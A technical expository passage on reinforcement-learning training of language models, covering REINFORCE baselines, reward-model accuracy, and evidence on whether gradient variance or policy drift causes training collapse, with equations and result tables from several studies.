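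Shared parameters can also keep the noise from vanishing. Suppose a model is trained on two equally common yes-or-no prompts, where the correct answer is "yes" to one and "no" to the other, and its single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability $p$ of "yes" on both. Changing $\theta$ raises the chance of a correct answer on one prompt by as much as it lowers it on the other, so the true gradient is zero at every $\theta$. But the mean square of a REINFORCE estimate is $\tfrac12p(1-p)$, or $\tfrac18$ at $p=\tfrac12$. A real model has far more capacity to tell prompts apart, but where prompts need conflicting changes to the same parameters, the noise can persist after their average gradient has vanished.

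### Baselines with equal variance and different results

The convergence guarantee depends on the gradient estimator only through its mean and variance. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond variance reduction* that estimators with the same mean and variance can lead to different policies. The variance is a parabola in the baseline with its minimum at $b^*$, so the baselines $b^*+c$ and $b^*-c$ give the same variance for any $c$, and they also give the same expected gradient.

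The two-outcome model at $p=\tfrac12$ illustrates the mechanism. There $b^*=\tfrac12$, and the baselines −0.5 and 1.5 both have a variance of $\tfrac14$:

| Baseline | Estimate after a success | Estimate after a failure | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

With the low baseline, each update makes the sampled outcome more likely, even if it was a failure, so early failures can lead to more failures. Chung and colleagues call this *committal* behavior. The high baseline makes the sampled outcome less likely, whether it was a success or a failure, which keeps the policy exploring.

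Chung and colleagues' main experiments use *natural* policy gradient, which in effect divides each update by the probability of the sampled action. They ran 15 trials for each baseline on a problem with three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0. With the minimum-variance baseline $b^*$ and with $b^*-\tfrac12$, some runs settled permanently on the second-best action. With $b^*+\tfrac12$, all 15 reached the best one. They also proved that the minimum-variance baseline has a positive probability of this failure, while another baseline with *higher* variance reaches the optimum with certainty.

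This doesn't contradict the convergence guarantee, because dividing by a probability that can approach zero makes the variance unbounded. Williams's two-action learner, which could settle on the worse action, also takes steps that grow as an action becomes rare. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that natural policy gradient reaches the optimum if the baseline is the policy's expected reward, even though the variance remains unbounded. It attributes the improvement to less aggressive updates rather than lower variance.

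Ordinary REINFORCE has bounded variance on these problems, but the baseline still affects the path the policy takes during training. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng et al., 2026) compares the minimum-variance baseline with the expected-reward baseline on a problem with three actions and two equally common environments. The actions have rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 in one environment and half as much in the other. The policy starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and only the baseline can depend on the environment.

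In the first environment, the minimum-variance baseline starts at 0.704 and the expected reward, used as the other baseline, starts at 0.820. The second-best action's reward of 0.8 lies between them. Sampling that action once lowers the best action's probability from 0.5 to 0.279 with the minimum-variance baseline but raises it to 0.547 with the expected reward. Over 20,000 runs of 1,000 updates, the best action's average probability reached 0.9777 with the minimum-variance baseline and 0.9998 with the expected reward. In 2.2% of the runs with the minimum-variance baseline, the policy still favored the second-best action at the end.

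Liu and colleagues nevertheless defend the role of variance in the theory by proving that the minimum-variance baseline gives the highest lower bound on the expected gain from a single update, at every learning rate. But this bound does not determine which responses the updates reinforce, or how that changes what the policy samples next.

How much this matters depends on the step size. Liu and colleagues used a learning rate of 10, and $1/L$ is at most 6.9 in their problem, so the convergence proof doesn't cover their runs. With very small steps, many samples average out before the policy changes much, so the policy follows nearly the same path with any unbiased baseline. Language-model training uses small learning rates and averages hundreds of responses per update, which should weaken the effect, but none of these experiments measured it in a language model.

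### The reward in the theorem

All of these guarantees, including the global ones, concern the reward used in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, that reward only approximates what people want. In Razin and colleagues' 2025 analysis, a reward model's *accuracy*, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly, determines whether raising its reward also raises the true reward, and its reward variance determines how fast training can proceed. They prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one if the accurate model gives all likely responses nearly the same reward. In some of their experiments, training on a learned reward gave better results than training on the true reward, because the learned reward varied more.

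Fast optimization is harmful when the reward model ranks the wrong response first. Suppose it gives 1 to a confident but false answer, 0.9 to a correct one, and less to everything else. The bandit theorems then imply that a policy with one logit per response will converge, with certainty, to the false answer.

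## Does gradient variance cause training collapse?

Some reinforcement learning runs improve for hundreds of updates and then lose most of what they gained. This sudden or lasting loss of accuracy is called *training collapse*, and it often comes with a surge in the norm of the batch gradient.

Li, Quan and colleagues defined failure in advance for the "Two Clocks" experiments. A run fails when its accuracy drops below half of its best value so far. If that never happens, it fails when the gradient norm rises above four times its early median and is above that level again in at least three of the next eight batches. The norm alone would have missed some failures, because in some runs accuracy collapsed while the norm stayed near its usual level, and in others every response ran to the length limit and the gradient became exactly zero. Two runs collapsed and later recovered.

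Training collapse has two main explanations. The variance explanation is that noisy gradient estimates produce bad updates that the policy does not recover from. The drift explanation is that many updates in a consistent direction move the policy out of the region where its training signal is reliable.

### Variance measurements before collapse

The main evidence for the variance explanation comes from the Optimal Token Baseline study. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with several baselines, making one update per batch of fresh responses. With the group mean as the baseline, gradient variance was high before the gradient norm surged and accuracy fell.

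They did not measure the variance directly, because that would require a separate gradient for every response. For a batch of $N$ responses they computed

$$\widehat V=\frac1{N-1}\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\widehat W_iA_i^2-\lVert\hat g\rVert^2\Big),$$

where $A_i$ is the reward minus the baseline and $\widehat W_i$ adds up the squared logit-gradient norms of the response's tokens. The first term stands in for the average squared length of a response's gradient. But it is in logit units, while $\lVert\hat g\rVert^2$ is in parameter units, and the formula leaves out the unknown constant that relates them.

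The estimate also rises when the model becomes less sure of its tokens or writes longer responses, and both can be early symptoms of a policy that is already deteriorating. And when noise makes up nearly all of a batch gradient's squared length, as it did at the "Two Clocks" checkpoints, a surge in the gradient norm is mostly a surge in variance, so seeing the two together does not show that one caused the other.

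### Preventing collapse with a different baseline

The comparison runs are stronger evidence. Training collapsed when the baseline was the group mean, the leave-one-out mean, a mean weighted by response length, or a mean weighted by total squared score length, but remained stable with the Optimal Token Baseline.

The contrast was sharper when the model could run Python code over up to five turns. Most of the other methods collapsed within about 100 updates. SimpleTIR, a method that discards invalid responses, lasted longer but eventually collapsed. SimpleTIR's best score on AIME 2024 was 37.9, compared with 41.5 for the Optimal Token Baseline and 27.6 for GRPO. The Optimal Token Baseline also remained stable with responses of up to 16,000 tokens, with ten turns, and with a 14B model. All the experiments used Qwen models and mathematical tasks.

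These results show that the choice of baseline can prevent collapse, but they don't establish that variance is the reason. A baseline also changes which responses an update reinforces, and Chung and colleagues found that baselines with equal gradient variance can lead to different policies. The Optimal Token Baseline also doesn't minimize the gradient variance.

The group-size experiment suggests that variance was not the cause of collapse. Li and colleagues used batches of 128, which appears to mean 128 prompts, since smaller groups used fewer tokens. Each update would then use 512 responses with groups of 4 and 2,048 with groups of 16, so the variance from sampling responses would be about four times as large with groups of 4. Yet training was stable with the Optimal Token Baseline and groups of 4, while it collapsed with the group mean and groups of 16. The stable run therefore had noisier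 gradients, unless the new baseline removed about three-quarters of the variance of each response's gradient.

A cleaner test would keep the baseline fixed and change only the noise.

### Uneven weights on old responses

Huang and colleagues found that a drop in effective sample size is an early warning of collapse in asynchronous training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on responses up to ten updates old and truncated the importance weights at 8. The effective sample size fell first, then the gap between the current policy and the one that generated the responses widened abruptly, and reward and accuracy dropped. They saw the same pattern on grade-school mathematics and arithmetic puzzles, and concluded that a few heavily weighted responses had dominated the updates.

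This sequence fits the drift explanation equally well. Importance weights become uneven as the policy moves, so steady drift would also lower the effective sample size before accuracy fell. VCPO's remedy doesn't distinguish between the explanations either, because lowering the learning rate when the effective sample size falls slows drift as well as reducing noise.

Huang and colleagues also tried the Optimal Token Baseline, which was derived for fresh responses, on responses up to 12 updates old. It did not reliably prevent collapse in the 1.5B model they used.

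### Three laws for the time of failure

"Two Clocks" tests more directly whether drift or noise causes training to fail. Li, Quan and colleagues removed PPO-style clipping of importance weights from 21 runs and recorded how many responses each run used before it failed. They varied the number of responses per update, $b$, by a factor of 32 and the learning rate by a factor of nearly 6.

Suppose a run fails after moving a distance $D$ in the direction of the average gradient. When noise dominates, AdamW's average step has length $\eta\sqrt b\,\lVert\nabla J\rVert/\sigma$. After $N$ responses it has taken $N/b$ such steps, so it reaches $D$ at

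$$N_{\text{fail}}=\frac{D\sigma}{\lVert\nabla J\rVert}\cdot\frac{\sqrt b}{\eta}.$$

If noise moves the policy instead, each update adds a step of length about $\eta$ in a random direction. Random steps partly cancel, so the distance after $N/b$ updates is $\eta\sqrt{N/b}$, and training fails after $N_{\text{fail}}=D^2b/\eta^2$ responses. A third possibility is that the number of responses before failure depends on the learning rate but not on $b$.

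| Law | $N_{\text{fail}}$ proportional to | Exponent of $b$ | Exponent of $1/\eta$ | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | $\sqrt b/\eta$ | 0.5 | 1 | −15.3 |
| Random walk | $b/\eta^2$ | 1 | 2 | −24.7 |
| No batch effect | $1/\eta$ | 0 | 1 | −23.9 |
| Best fit to the 18 failed runs | | 0.24 | 0.64 | |
| Best fit to all 21 runs | | 0.47 | 0.72 | −14.0 |

A higher log-likelihood means a better fit. A statistical test rejects the random walk and the law with no batch effect ($p<0.0001$ for each) but not the drift law ($p\approx0.29$). Doubling the learning rate should halve the number of responses before failure under the drift law and quarter it under the random walk. The fitted exponents imply a reduction by a factor of only about 1.6, which is weaker than either law predicts. For the failed runs alone, the 90% interval for the exponent is 0.29 to 0.96, which narrowly excludes the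 drift law's value of 1.

With learning rates set by the square-root rule, runs with batches of 4,096 responses failed after 56 to 80 updates and a run with a batch of 512 failed after 648, so they used a similar total number of responses. The drift law and the random walk both predict this, because $\sqrt b/\eta$ and $b/\eta^2$ stay constant under the square-root rule. The comparison is therefore evidence only against the law with no batch effect.

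Comparing two other settings separates drift from noise better. Updates on 64 responses at a learning rate of $1.7\times10^{-5}$ have about the same average movement as updates on 192 responses at $10^{-5}$, but they are noisier. Accuracy halved after about 450 updates in the noisier setting, and after about 420 and 250 updates in two runs of the other. If the collapse were a random walk, the noisier setting should have failed after a third as many updates as the other.

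However, the point at which individual runs fail varies widely. With 512 responses per update and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, one run collapsed after about 30,000 responses and another had not failed after 147,000. Fourteen of the 18 failed runs were within a factor of 1.5 of the drift law's prediction. The fits use a single 1.5B model trained on mathematics, with at most two seeds per setting. In a smaller check on a 7B model from the same family, runs at two batch sizes failed after response counts that differed by a factor of 1.3.

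Exceptionally large gradients don't seem to have caused these failures. A run that capped the norm of the batch gradient at 1.0 still failed after 36,000 responses, much like comparable runs without the cap.

In the drift law, $\sigma$ appears in the numerator. With AdamW, noisier gradients shorten the average step and so delay collapse. Taken literally, the law implies that lowering the variance at a fixed learning rate would make collapse happen *sooner*. The Optimal Token Baseline had the opposite effect, but it changed more than the variance.

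### How clipping delays failure

With clipping restored, small-batch runs lasted about twice as long. Runs with batches of 4,096 did not fail within the budget of 98,304 responses at the learning rate set by the square-root rule. At twice that rate, they failed after 87,000 responses with clipping and 21,000 without it.

Li, Quan and colleagues attribute the benefit of clipping to slower drift, since clipping limits how far a single batch can push the policy. Clipping would also remove much of the variance if the gradient it discards is mostly noise. When they replayed saved checkpoints, clipping removed only about 0.5% of the large batch's tokens, but the gradient from those tokens had more than half the norm of the full gradient.

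Widening the clipping range sped up early learning, so accuracy reached 15% after 10,000 responses instead of 14,000. Accuracy then fell, and one of the two runs collapsed after 90,000 responses.

### Collapse times in asynchronous training

Asynchronous training shows a similar dependence on the learning rate. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on competition mathematics. They copied the current policy to the generating machines only once every 8, 16 or 32 updates. The table shows the number of updates before the training reward collapsed, which was the same for both models:

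| Updates between copies | $\eta=10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Every run collapsed when the product of the learning rate and the copying interval was at least $3.2\times10^{-6}$, and none collapsed when it was $1.6\times10^{-6}$ or below. Among the runs that collapsed, the timing depended only on the learning rate. With a learning rate ten times lower, collapse took ten times as long, whereas under a random walk it would have taken a hundred times as long.

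The agreement is less exact than it looks, because Song and colleagues recorded each collapse at the first copied policy that showed it. With 32 updates between copies, they could not have recorded a collapse before update 32. They ran most settings with one seed, though three seeds of the 3B model at the longest interval gave identical collapse times.

Four more 3B runs, with 32 updates between copies and learning rates from $5\times10^{-8}$ to $8\times10^{-8}$, trained for about 1,400 updates without collapsing. If they had followed the pattern in the table, they would have collapsed after less than half as many updates, so stable runs were not simply slow to collapse.

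Song and colleagues attribute both regularities to feedback. Old responses bias the gradient, and the bound on that bias grows with the distance the policy has moved since it was last copied. If the bias pushes the policy further in the direction it is already moving, the movement sustains itself above a threshold learning rate. AdamW limits the length of each step, so the time to leave the reliable region depends mainly on the learning rate. Noise is stabilizing here too, because the threshold is proportional to the noise level. Feedback can sustain the movement only if it is strong relative to the noise.

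They also measured the cosine similarity between successive gradients. It settled near zero in stable runs and stayed elevated through much of the short runs at the two highest learning rates, as we would expect if the updates moved in a consistent direction. In runs near the stability threshold, it rose only shortly before collapse, so a low cosine does not guarantee that a run won't collapse.

The sum of the learning rates up to collapse was $3.2\times10^{-5}$ for the Llama models and twice that for Qwen3-8B, again on mathematics. The "Two Clocks" run with a batch of 512 reached nearly 200 times the Llama value before it failed, even allowing for its warm-up. The limit evidently differs between setups, so a trainer would have to measure it for each one.

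### Collapse without noise

Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, proved that training can collapse even without sampling noise. They consider updates of a fixed length $h$ and a single prompt with success probability $p$. Let $a$ be the average score of correct responses minus that of incorrect ones, measured along the update's direction. One update changes the log-odds of success, $\log(p/(1-p))$, by $ah$, with an error of at most $(\ell+8m^2)h^2$, where $m$ bounds the length of a response's score and $\ell$ bounds how fast the score changes with the parameters.

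For small $h$ the first term dominates, and every update helps if $a$ is positive and

$$h\le\frac{a}{2(\ell+8m^2)}.$$

They also construct a problem in which every update longer than $60a/(\ell+m^2)$, within a certain range, reduces the success probability, which approaches zero. A short enough step in the same direction would increase it.

A long step can lower the success probability even when a short step in the same direction raises it. Suppose a prompt has one correct response with probability 0.5 and two wrong ones with probability 0.25 each. A step of length $h$ multiplies their weights by $e^{0.1h}$, $e^{h}$ and $e^{-h}$, and softmax then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A step of 0.1 raises the success probability to 0.501, but a step of 1 lowers it to 0.417 because the weight of one wrong response grows far more than that of the correct one.

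This does not contradict the convergence guarantee, in which steps shrink with the gradient. Suk and Duan's steps keep their length as the gradient vanishes, and AdamW's steps do much the same. The step lengths they prove safe and unsafe differ by a factor of at least 540, so a trainer can't use the theorem to choose a learning rate, but it shows that safe steps must become shorter as responses get longer. Suk and Duan also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three mathematics datasets, but they compared accuracy with the accumulated alignment of the updates and did not search for the learning rate at which training collapses.

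### Can both explanations be true?

The two explanations may apply to different runs. The Optimal Token Baseline study used each batch of fresh responses for only one update, so there was almost no bias from old responses. Only a small mismatch between the generation and training software remained, and correcting for it did not prevent collapse in the tasks with Python code. The feedback Song and colleagues describe therefore can't easily explain those failures. High variance could explain them, but so could update steps that were too long.

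Drift and variance can also reinforce each other. Drift makes the importance weights more uneven, which makes the next updates noisier, and a bad update can cause more drift.

Collapse can require some noise, even if the amount hardly matters. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) analyzes training without an answer key, where a response earns a reward if it agrees with the majority of the model's own answers. Because problems share parameters, training on all of them can strengthen a slight accidental preference for one answer until the model always gives it.

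In this model, a perfectly balanced policy would never collapse without noise. But the number of training problems at which collapse begins is proportional to $\ln(1/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the size of the accidental preference that noise creates. A batch 100 times larger makes $\delta$ ten times smaller, which adds 2.3 to the logarithm. If the logarithm was 5, the critical number rises by only 46%. The other studies use an automatic checker, which does not reward agreement with the majority, so this mechanism may not operate in them.

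For training on reused or old responses, the evidence favors drift over variance as the cause of collapse, because collapse times depend on the learning rate much more weakly than they would under a random walk. Variance is still a plausible cause when training on fresh responses, but no experiment has isolated it.

### Why the convergence guarantee does not settle the matter

If the guarantee's premises held, the expected reward could fall by at most $L\eta^2\sigma^2/(2B)$ per update. In the earlier example with $L=10$, $\sigma^2=100$, $\eta=0.005$ and $B=1{,}000$, this limit is 0.0000125 per update, or 0.00125 over 100 updates. A single run could still do worse by chance, but training could not collapse abruptly on average.

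The runs in these studies did not satisfy the proof's premises, because they used AdamW and many of them used old responses without fully correcting the bias. The proof therefore does not limit how far their reward could fall. But violating the premises does not imply that the reward will fall, because they are sufficient for progress, not necessary. Song and colleagues' stable runs also used AdamW and old responses, and they kept improving.

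A small average gradient doesn't rule out collapse either. When every response in a "Two Clocks" run hit the length limit, the gradient was exactly zero, presumably because all the responses earned the same reward. Suppose a run has a squared gradient norm of 0.01 for 1,000 updates, then collapses into this state for the next 9,000. Its average squared gradient norm falls from 0.01 to 0.001, a tenfold improvement by the guarantee's measure, even though the run has collapsed.
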